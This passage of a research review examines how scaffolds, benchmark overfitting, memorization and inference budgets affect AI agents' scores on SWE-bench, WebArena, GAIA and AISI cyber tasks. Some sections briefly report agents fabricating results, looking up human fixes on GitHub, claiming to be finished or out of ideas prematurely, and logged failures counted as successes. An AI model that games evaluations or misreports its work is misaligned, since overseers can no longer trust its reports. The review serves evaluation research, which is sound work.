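|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The fullest scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points. On 100 tasks, a gain of 8.5 points is close to the margin of error, but all three models improved in both runs. The fullest scaffold wasn't always more expensive. With GPT-5.4 it cost $23 and the minimal one cost $34, while with GLM-5.1 it cost $21 and the minimal one cost $13.

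Zhang and colleagues compared the influence of scaffolds and models by calculating two variances. HV is the variance in a model's score across scaffolds, averaged over the models. MV is the variance in scores across models within one scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. HV was 18.5 and MV was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Wang and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the medical tasks and got values between 0.18 and 0.64.

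The main reason for this disagreement is probably the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which keeps MV small. Wang and colleagues' five models differed much more. When they restricted the calculation to three of them, the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45. The ratio therefore depends on which models and scaffolds a researcher includes, and it can't show in general which of the two matters more. A buyer choosing between two equally strong models may well gain more from improving the scaffold than from switching models, but that doesn't make the scaffold a substitute for a much better model.

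The minimal scaffold in this experiment was also weak. It allowed 50 steps, and the logs show that the agent often reached a plausible fix but ran out of steps or broke something else in the program. Liu and Han got over 70% on a larger set of SWE-bench tasks with a small open model in mini-SWE-agent, another minimal scaffold. The tasks and limits differ, but GPT-5.4's 55% is poor by comparison. The experiment tested repairs to a weak loop, which is different from adding features to a good one.

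### Small models that stop too early

The scaffold can also make a large difference to models small enough to run on a laptop. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) test their scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters against three open-source scaffolds on 18 tasks that require the agent to produce files. With a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, Mingbird scored 0.82 out of 1 and the best of the other scaffolds scored 0.27. Averaged over four models, some of them larger, Mingbird scored 0.89 and the best of the others 0.63.

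The small model mostly failed in the other scaffolds because it stopped too early. In 53 of 54 runs it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety, and 31 of the runs scored zero. Mingbird checks the working folder when the model reports that it has finished, and continues the run if the required files are missing or faulty.

Wang and Huang switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on 18 new tasks, and the score fell by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.25. Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap, so the program has to enforce it. The evidence for the rest of the scaffold is weaker. In separate trials of other features, two changed the agent's behaviour without a detectable effect on the score, three were never triggered, and one removed information it was supposed to protect.

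The comparison with rivals is less reliable than the test of the checks, because Wang and Huang designed both the winning scaffold and the tasks. They also ran everything on Windows, while the rival scaffolds are built for large cloud models and the command lines of other operating systems. However, Mingbird came first or tied for first in all three parts of an outside benchmark for customer-service agents.

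### Why some comparisons find large gaps and others none

A weak or badly fitting baseline is the most common explanation for the large gaps. This explanation risks being circular, since any scaffold that loses could be called a bad fit, so it matters whether there are independent signs of trouble, such as runs that cost hundreds of dollars and solve nothing, tool calls that the scaffold rejects, or agents that stop after two minutes. These signs appear on SWE-bench Verified Mini and in the work on medical tasks and small models. They are missing for CORE-Agent, and nobody has identified what held Opus 4.5 back. The comparisons that found little difference mostly used well-made scaffolds and models that could finish the task in any of them.

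Training a model inside its maker's scaffold could also produce a large gap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, an advantage that outsiders could not easily copy, but they can't tell from their data whether this is happening. Apart from CORE-Bench, the best evidence for it is the lead of a few points that Raghavendra and colleagues found for developers' own scaffolds on *SWE Atlas*. Zhang and colleagues also quote a larger lead for Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. However, METR and Arjmandi found no significant advantage for the makers' scaffolds, and GPT-OSS solved none of the medical browser tasks in Codex, its own maker's scaffold, but did best in Anthropic's Claude Code. Some models may do better in their makers' scaffolds, but this isn't a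 general rule.

The leaderboard's developers had assumed that one scaffold could serve all models fairly, but after the CORE-Bench result they began considering scaffolds matched to particular models. If tuning the model and scaffold together turns out to be important, independent developers would have to keep adjusting their scaffolds to each new model, while the companies that train models could adjust both.

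Differences in tools could partly explain why the simple loop did worse on GAIA. But more tools aren't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the number of tools from 15 to 2. Performance depends on whether the model can call the tools it needs without trouble, as the tests with hidden tools also show.

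Unequal budgets could plausibly explain part of the gap only on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where the better scaffold cost several times as much. On CORE-Bench the better scaffold cost less, and on GAIA the structured scaffolds used fewer tool calls than the loop they beat. Spending more also doesn't reliably help. When Kapoor and colleagues raised models' reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. None of these studies tested the weaker scaffold with retries up to the better scaffold's budget, so the gaps don't contradict the finding that plain retries often match elaborate designs.

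The type of task only partly explains how much scaffolds matter. Most of the null results come from coding, where a command line is enough for nearly everything, and scaffolds mattered more for long patient histories and web browsing. But SWE-bench Verified Mini and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues are also coding tests, on the same kind of bug reports for which Liu and Han found almost no difference. Since the tasks are so similar, the scaffolds themselves must account for most of the contrast between these results.

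The better scaffold was sometimes the more elaborate one, but not consistently.

| Comparison | Better scaffold | More elaborate? |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | More features, but less tailored to the task |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-agent | More specialised, without a planner or helper agents |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude models | Planner-actor-rater | Yes, but with different tools from the simple loop |
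| GAIA Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Planner-then-executor | More than the simple loop, less than planner-actor-rater |
| Zhang and colleagues' coding test | Full scaffold | Yes, against a weak loop |
| Hermes on medical browser tasks | Tool search off | No, simpler |
| Small models on a laptop | Mingbird | More checks, but the rivals are full scaffolds too |

Several of the additions that clearly helped each address one kind of failure. Summaries let a run continue when its history no longer fits in the context window, a visible plan stops some models from giving up, and a completion check catches a model that claims to have finished when it hasn't. These additions do little for a model that already finishes its work within the available context. A developer can find out whether an agent needs them by reading the logs of its failed runs. If most of those runs end with a wrong answer instead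 of no answer, these additions are unlikely to help much.

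## Whether leaderboard gains carry over to other tasks

The logs developers use to improve a scaffold usually come from a benchmark, and developers often measure the improvement on the same benchmark. A higher score may mean the scaffold has become better at that kind of work, or only that it now suits those particular tasks.

### How a scaffold comes to fit a benchmark

A scaffold can become overfitted to a benchmark without anyone cheating. Most agent benchmarks have no more than a few hundred public tasks. A developer runs the agent, reads the failures, adds a rule that would have prevented some of them, and runs it again. Each change is reasonable, but after many rounds the scaffold contains a lot of knowledge about the test. Kapoor and colleagues consider this much more serious than a model having seen the test in training, because a developer can write the knowledge directly into the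 agent. In principle, a table of correct answers would score 100% on many benchmarks.

Choosing the best-scoring version of a scaffold inflates its score even when none of the versions contains such knowledge. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on 100 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The versions will average about 50%, but the best will typically score about 59%. On new tasks, that version would score about 50%.

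### The STeP agent on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. STeP led its leaderboard in mid-2024 with a score of 35.8%, more than double the best score in WebArena's own paper and over 10 points ahead of the next best agent.

Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP contained hard-coded policies, meaning fixed procedures for particular benchmark tasks. For example, several Reddit tasks involve visiting a user's profile, and STeP's policy was to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's web address. If Reddit changed the form of its addresses, the policy would lead to a missing page, whereas a person would click on the name. An agent may need such policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks add up. If each use had a 1% chance of failing, a task with 30 uses would go wrong about a quarter of the time.

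STeP's developers, unlike WebArena's, wanted to combine policies to complete a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that hard-coding makes sense for that. A company that fills in the same ten online forms every day might want such an agent. STeP's 35.8% score is misleading only as an estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar websites. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, since that is easier than inspecting every agent for them.

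### What a benchmark should hold back

The usual protection is a holdout, a set of test tasks that the agent's developers never see. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its holdout should differ from the public tasks. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable holdout.

| Level | What the benchmark measures | What to hold back | Suitable holdout |
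|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One fixed kind of problem, such as school maths | More problems of that kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as shopping on a site that gets redesigned | Examples with changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

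Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even counting holdouts that developers only planned to add. Seven had none and no plans for one. WebShop qualified because its developers also tested agents on real shopping sites. The household game ALFWorld did not, because its new games contain the same six types of task as the old ones. GAIA keeps the answers to 300 questions private, which prevents developers from tuning an agent to them, but these questions may be of the same kind as the public ones, so they can't show how an agent would do in other fields. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level of generality a benchmark's developers had in mind, and different guesses would change the count.

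### Published scores that others could not reproduce

In their 2024 study comparing elaborate scaffolds with plain retries on HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues also checked published scores against the average of five new runs.

| Agent | Published | New runs |
|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
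| GPT-4 alone, in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% |

The low score for GPT-4 without a scaffold is the most serious of these errors, because a weak baseline makes any scaffold look good. Updates to GPT-4 don't explain the low score, since the June 2023 version scored 86.5%.

Some causes were simple mistakes. LATS's developers checked some solutions against only part of the tests, which added about 3 points. They also left out four problems, and Reflexion's developers left out three. Neither group reported this. The LDB paper credited GPT-3.5 with programs that GPT-4 had written. STeP's developers left out eight WebArena tasks, and their logs recorded some failures as successes. In one of these failures, WebArena's copy of Reddit blocked a post because the agent had posted too often, and the agent gave up but still received full marks.

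Kapoor and colleagues mostly blame a lack of standards. HumanEval was made for models without scaffolds, so each team that tested a scaffold on it adapted it differently.

Some evaluation practices have improved since 2024. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs every scaffold with the same software and keeps the logs. SWE-bench's maintainers make only general fixes to their minimal scaffold and don't tune it to raise scores. Many papers on scaffold design now test on tasks that weren't used to develop the scaffold. But public benchmarks have had more time to end up in models' training data, and models can now do the repeated tuning that people used to do by hand.

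### What models remember of SWE-bench

SWE-bench's bug reports and their fixes are public, so models may have seen both in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested this by giving models a bug report without any code and asking which file contained the bug. Models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. General familiarity with famous projects could explain part of the gap.

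The maintainers of SWE-bench (2025) checked for copied solutions by comparing submissions with the original human fixes. On average, 6.7% of the answers on SWE-bench Verified matched exactly, and only one entry exceeded 13%. That entry's 78.7% was due to an upload error, and only 3.2% of the answers that counted towards its score matched. These results make wholesale copying unlikely, but they can't rule out partial memory, because a model that remembers roughly how a bug was fixed may still write different code.

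OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has more direct evidence. GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. In another task, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the bug report, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

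OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has newer and longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. That leaves about 70% of the tasks sound, so an agent that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, either because the tests are too lax or because the model guesses or remembers what they require.

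Agents can also look up the answer. Epoch AI's version of the benchmark blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix, according to its guide, *SWE-bench Verified*. In a study of other projects, METR had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

When two scaffolds use the same model, any solutions the model has memorized should help both, so memorization is unlikely to give one a large false advantage. But it could hide a real difference, because better search tools help little if the model has already memorized where the bug is. The near-zero average difference that Liu and Han found on SWE-bench is therefore weaker evidence than the same result would be on tasks the model had not seen in training.

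### Automatic search for better scaffolds

Several methods published in 2026 automate the tuning of scaffolds, which their developers call "harness evolution". A typical search works like this:

1. A program runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks.
2. A model reads the logs and proposes a change to the prompts, tools or code.
3. The program tests the new version and decides whether to keep it.
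4. After a number of rounds, the best version becomes the final scaffold.

Researchers can then run the final scaffold on tasks that the search never used, which tests directly whether the gains carry over.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no gain on average. It used a method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) to search for better scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The search used 45 tasks, another 10 were used to choose which version to keep, and 34 were for the final test. Averaged over three models, the score was 63.2% both before and after the search. In a separate experiment on all 89 tasks, in which the agents could not see the tests, the model scored 72.3% when it chose among five ordinary attempts. The scaffold found by the search scored 67.4%, slightly less than a single attempt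 in the original scaffold (68.2%). However, the search tried only five versions, and a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran longer searches, applying four methods to two starting scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Codex, on Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of banking tasks. Of the 16 resulting scaffolds, 10 did better than their starting scaffold on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. Their figures imply an average gain of about 1.6 points on unseen tasks and 2.8 points on the tasks whose logs had guided the search. The method that gained nothing in the other study improved in all four settings here, so that study's shorter search may explain its result.

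The gains mostly disappeared on other benchmarks. Seven of the 16 scaffolds had a higher success rate than the original scaffold, and the average change was +0.3 points for those developed on banking and −0.5 points for those developed on Terminal-Bench. All 16 also lost some tasks that the original had solved at least once in eight runs, though chance alone would cause some losses.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), such a search gave a text-classification scaffold a rule that picks a prompt according to the number of categories and the average length of their names. Like STeP's hand-written policies, the rule fits known cases. On three new sets of texts, the searched scaffold slightly beat the original on two at the first attempt. But with 64 attempts per text, the share of texts for which it found the right answer was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the original's. *Do Agent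 Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar problem with GEPA, a method for improving prompts, whose early gains did not carry over well when new tasks arrived.

Other searches have produced scaffolds that work on new tasks. The table shows results from *DarwinX* (2026), *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *AutoSaddler* (2026), which also tested an earlier method, Meta-Harness.

| Method | Test | Original scaffold | Searched scaffold |
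|---|---|---|---|
| DarwinX | Unseen command-line tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| DarwinX | Real web requests, after a search on artificial ones | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| HarnessCompass | Unseen tasks with a different model | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| AutoSaddler | Unseen assistant tasks with a weaker model | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Meta-Harness | The same assistant tasks and weaker model | 30.0% | 30.2% |

*HarnessBank* (2026) has one of the more careful designs. It chose each winning scaffold by its training score and then scored it once on sealed tasks, so trying many versions during the search could not inflate the result. All six gains it reports were statistically significant.

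These successes come from papers that introduce a method, whose developers have reason to present it well. But *AutoSaddler* also provides direct evidence that guarding against overfitting helps. Its score fell to 26.9%, below the original scaffold's, without the step that selects for general usefulness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes another precaution, drawing each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks so that a change has to work in several fields at once.

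A scaffold can also be valuable for one task without helping on others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents revise their own scaffold while playing the 25 unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 in a fixed scaffold with the same 2,000-action limit, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 instead of 21.1. The agents wrote tools for particular games, such as one that compares successive screens.

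### Moving a scaffold to another model

A scaffold tuned with one model often helps other models. The scaffold from *Agentic Harness Engineering* raised the scores of five other models by 2.3 to 10.1 points. But the test used the same Terminal-Bench tasks the scaffold was tuned on, so it can't show that the gains extend to new tasks. Two rival methods tuned on Terminal-Bench did worse than the starting scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and used 11 to 29% more tokens.

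*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that scaffolds developed on short programming exercises also helped on SWE-bench Pro and on a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages. Scaffolds developed with a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified also worked with DeepSeek models. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), transfer to other models depended on which model wrote the scaffold. On GAIA, nearly all the scaffolds written by Claude and Kimi models helped other models more than the one they were tuned for, but every scaffold written by GPT-5.6 Sol failed to run with one of the other models.

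In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do part of the scaffold's work. The small model shortens the history before the main model sees it and rejects actions that seem pointless, such as repeating a check. They trained it only on SWE-bench runs, then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with five models not used in training.

| Model | Standard scaffold | HarnessBridge | Change in input tokens |
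|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% | 22.5% | −91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 53.9% | −89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.4% | 53.9% | −44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.3% | 57.3% | −8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 65.2% | −27% |

The largest improvement is four tasks out of 89, which could be luck. The savings are much clearer, though the figures leave out the tokens that the small model reads and writes. The benefit that carried over was mainly a lower cost for about the same success rate. Meta-Harness, which the study also tested, beat the standard scaffold in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two.

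### From passing tests to usable code

Even a gain that carries over to new benchmark tasks may not make an agent more useful at work. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted in a simple loop. Its code passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project without changes.

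Four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests missed. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a typical task. The agent had done much of the work on these four, but not all of it, even though they passed the tests. The sample is small, the time estimates are rough, and these projects have stricter standards than most.

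In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI solutions without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

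Neither study compared scaffolds. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project rules, so a good scaffold might improve the code's usability more than its test scores. But a developer who tunes a scaffold only by whether the tests pass won't learn whether it improves documentation or style.

### When scores are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% had serious faults. In one, the tests call a new function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the agent chooses the same name. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the report describes only one. The audit implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Other benchmarks also have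 faulty grading, including CORE-Bench, which rejected correct answers.

Most benchmarks also leave out human help. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The agents in METR's second study could not respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. But tests that include people are expensive, and the results depend on those people's skill.

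## How much a model gains after release

Most gains after release are smaller than the worried accounts claim. Elaborate scaffolds usually add little to a competent simple agent, and further training by outsiders has had mixed results. The one large exception is a bigger inference budget, which can add a great deal on tasks where the agent can check its own work, and which requires money rather than skill to provide.

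The early estimates were high partly because they started from models with little further training. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey counted step-by-step reasoning, tool use and following instructions as enhancements. Companies now train their models to do all three before release, so outsiders can't gain much by adding them again.

### METR's measurement with GPT-4

METR measured the gains directly in March 2024. Its 195 tasks ranged from programming puzzles and broken servers to GAIA questions and rough numerical estimates, and METR had used none of them while developing its agents. It tested four scaffolds, each building on the one before:

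- The basic scaffold let the model run shell and Python commands, which it wrote as plain text.
- The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- The third added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and tools for structured reasoning.
- The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

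In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks after only its initial training. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%, and METR's three upgrades raised its score to 38%. OpenAI's further training therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's fullest scaffold. METR's upgrades added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the data are consistent with any gain from zero to about 16 points.

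The same GPT-4 model did noticeably worse in AutoGPT and in a ready-made ReAct agent than in METR's basic scaffold. Small differences in prompts and tools can evidently make even a simple loop perform worse.

Much of OpenAI's gain came before release, because the company never offered the raw model to the public. The 25 points therefore don't measure how much outsiders can improve a finished product. They are more relevant to raw models whose weights are public or stolen.

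METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would bring out differences between these agents, and it included some groups of tasks only after an agent using GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group. A more even spread of difficulty would probably show smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may understate what that model could do.

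The estimates might also be too low. OpenAI may have already optimised GPT-4 for tasks like these, which would leave more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. It had also developed its methods mainly on GPT-4, which may have exaggerated GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 and made METR's 8 points look small by comparison. METR tentatively concluded that a competently trained model is hard to improve dramatically, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

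### The 2023 estimate for agents, recalculated

When Kapoor and colleagues reran HumanEval, GPT-3.5 in LATS no longer beat GPT-4, which removes the basis for the compute-equivalent gain of over 10 that Davidson and colleagues gave for agents. The new scores for GPT-3.5 alone (73.9%), GPT-3.5 in LATS (80.4%) and GPT-4 alone (89.6%) allow a fresh estimate. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and GPT-4 took ten times as much as GPT-3.5, the gain is

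10^((80.4 − 73.9)/(89.6 − 73.9)) ≈ 2.6

The same calculation with the June 2023 versions of both models gives about 1.6. These figures are rough because each depends on two models whose training compute is not public, but they are far below 10.

The remaining gain probably comes from the extra attempts. Plain retries beat LATS with GPT-4, but Kapoor and colleagues did not test retries with GPT-3.5, so the conclusion is an inference for that model. If it is right, the gain is smaller than the 2023 estimate but easier to get, because LATS is a research system with many settings and a programmer can add retries in a few lines of code.

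In another case from the 2023 survey, a version of AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 samples. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the extra samples were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold. Running the small model a million times takes roughly 33 times as much computation as running the large one 1,000 times. That is a lot for everyday use but practical for someone who needs to solve only a few problems. The method also requires example tests to filter the candidates.

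### Larger inference budgets

METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can use far more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI gave the agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed old history.

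Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Each further gain of 5 points would require doubling the budget again, until the success rate levelled off.

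Attack attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular proposes judging such budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first, because very small budgets produce almost no successes, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

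Longer tasks show a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

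This is the best recent evidence for the worried account, but it may not apply far beyond hacking, where an agent can test whether an exploit works and try something else if it doesn't. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a later AISI finding that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. Even in software, a larger budget hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in METR's test. AISI also could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because an agent can't use 50 million tokens without some way of managing its history.

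The number of tokens an agent needs grows much faster than the length of the task. According to The Decoder, AISI compared 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. From a minute to an hour, the task becomes 60 times as long and takes roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. Any fixed token limit will cut off the longest tasks first, and an agent may fail those tasks only because it ran out of tokens.

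### Scaffolds since METR's experiment

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also compares the strongest model of the time in a simple loop with the strongest agent using an outside developer's scaffold, both tested on SWE-bench. The difference was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding increased the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent.

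This scaffold effect is larger than the one METR found, but the comparison is less controlled. It uses the best of many scaffolds on a public benchmark and does not equalise inference budgets, so extra attempts and tailoring to the benchmark may account for part of the gap. The gap had also narrowed in the most recent tests. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. The near-zero average difference that Liu and Han found in 2026 fits the first two explanations better than the third.

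A more recent result, on AI research tasks, favours elaborate scaffolds. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 published machine-learning projects and asked them to beat each paper's reported result. They compared Modular, a scaffold based on one of METR's, with their own scaffold, ARG. ARG has the agent explore several lines of work as branches of a tree, backtrack from poor ones and reflect on failures. The table shows the share of runs that beat the published result, with average tokens per task in brackets.

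| Model and time allowed | Modular | ARG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, four runs of 6 hours | 9.4% (11.2 million) | 33.9% (10.3 million) |
| GPT-5, two runs of 12 hours | 15.6% (13.8 million) | 49.0% (16.1 million) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four runs of 6 hours | 24.5% (1.1 million) | 30.2% (9.0 million) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two runs of 12 hours | 22.9% (1.2 million) | 19.8% (2.9 million) |

Neither a larger token budget nor the checks for cheating can explain GPT-5's gain in the six-hour runs. ARG used slightly fewer tokens than Modular. Moukpe and colleagues flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour Modular runs for tricks such as made-up results, and none of its ARG runs. Even if every flagged run had been a real success, Modular would have reached only about 20%.

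However, Modular may have suited GPT-5 badly. In that scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. With Claude, ARG used eight times as many tokens as Modular for a gain of 6 points in the shorter runs, and it did slightly worse than Modular in the longer ones. Moukpe and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning scaffold, and adjusted ARG's limits to suit the task. They did not test ARG with its features removed one at a time, so it is unclear whether the tree search or something simpler made the difference.

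The improvements were also uneven, with the five most improved tasks accounting for 58% to 98% of the total, depending on the set-up. Longer runs raised GPT-5's success rate per run in ARG, but the share of tasks with at least one success fell from 62.5% to 56.2%, because GPT-5 had two attempts at each task instead of four. Someone who needs only one success may do better with more, shorter attempts.

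### Agents that stop before they have to

Scaffolds may partly bring out ability that agents have but don't use by default. Researchers call getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". A case study from June 2026 found that agents on optimisation tasks were badly under-elicited. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden AI judge would like. Claude could have a limited number of poems scored along the way.

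Two simple changes together roughly doubled the final score at every limit tested. One was a prompt that told the agent near-perfect results were possible and gave general advice on searching for them. The other was a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh one whenever it tried to finish, and gave the new agent the old one's notes. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,000 scored poems, telling the agent only that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

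Pushing the agents harder worked less well. When the scaffold told agents to keep improving after each submission, the agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed they had run out of useful ideas, although on average they had used less than half of the permitted scores. When the scaffold required agents to use 95% of the scores, they wasted many of them on instructions they had already tested. Adding a manager agent that divided the work among helpers did not improve results either.

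The study shows that a larger limit does little to help an agent that stops early, and that a simple prompt can sometimes fix this. But some of the gain came from a larger inference budget. In one comparison, regularly replacing the agent used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone. The prompt also included the fact that near-perfect scores were achievable, which people working on a real problem often don't know. All the tasks were of one artificial kind.

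### Prompts, further training and tools

Adding good examples to a prompt can be a very cheap way to improve an agent. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA by counting how often an agent found every Wikipedia article it needed. Automatically chosen examples, together with instructions on format, raised Llama-3 70B's score from 45% to 62%, but GPT-3.5's by only 3 points. For Llama, choosing the examples cost about three cents, although the longer prompts more than tripled the running cost.

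Skilled teams have made large gains by training models further for particular kinds of work. The retrained coding model, for example, gained about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified. AI agents have been much less successful at training models. In *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), six agents tried to improve models that handle images, sound and video. In 52.1% of the 48 pairings of agent and test, the resulting model was worse on average than the starting one, and the best agent's mean gain over eight tests was 0.73 points. Some agents also submitted final models that scored up to 5.4 points below the best version they had already tested.

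Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling it elicitation when training only makes a model more reliable at something it could already do, and creation when the model can do something that was previously out of reach. The distinction matters here because retries can partly substitute for elicitation. If a model already succeeds once in 20 attempts, someone with a good way to check its answers can get a success by retrying, without any training.

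*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that much of this training is elicitation. It compares two models on SWE-bench Verified before and after their developers' post-training. Both raw models could already edit code and run tests, but after a failed test they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time. After training, they did so 64% and 57% of the time. The raw and trained models used different scaffolds, so training may not account for the whole difference.

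Tools can let a model do tasks it could not do without them. AISI found that agents with web search and biology software could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions didn't name the sequences, but the agents still struggled to complete a whole design. Much of the gain from tools is available only once. If a test already gives the model a browser and a command line, outsiders can add less, unless they have specialised software or equipment.

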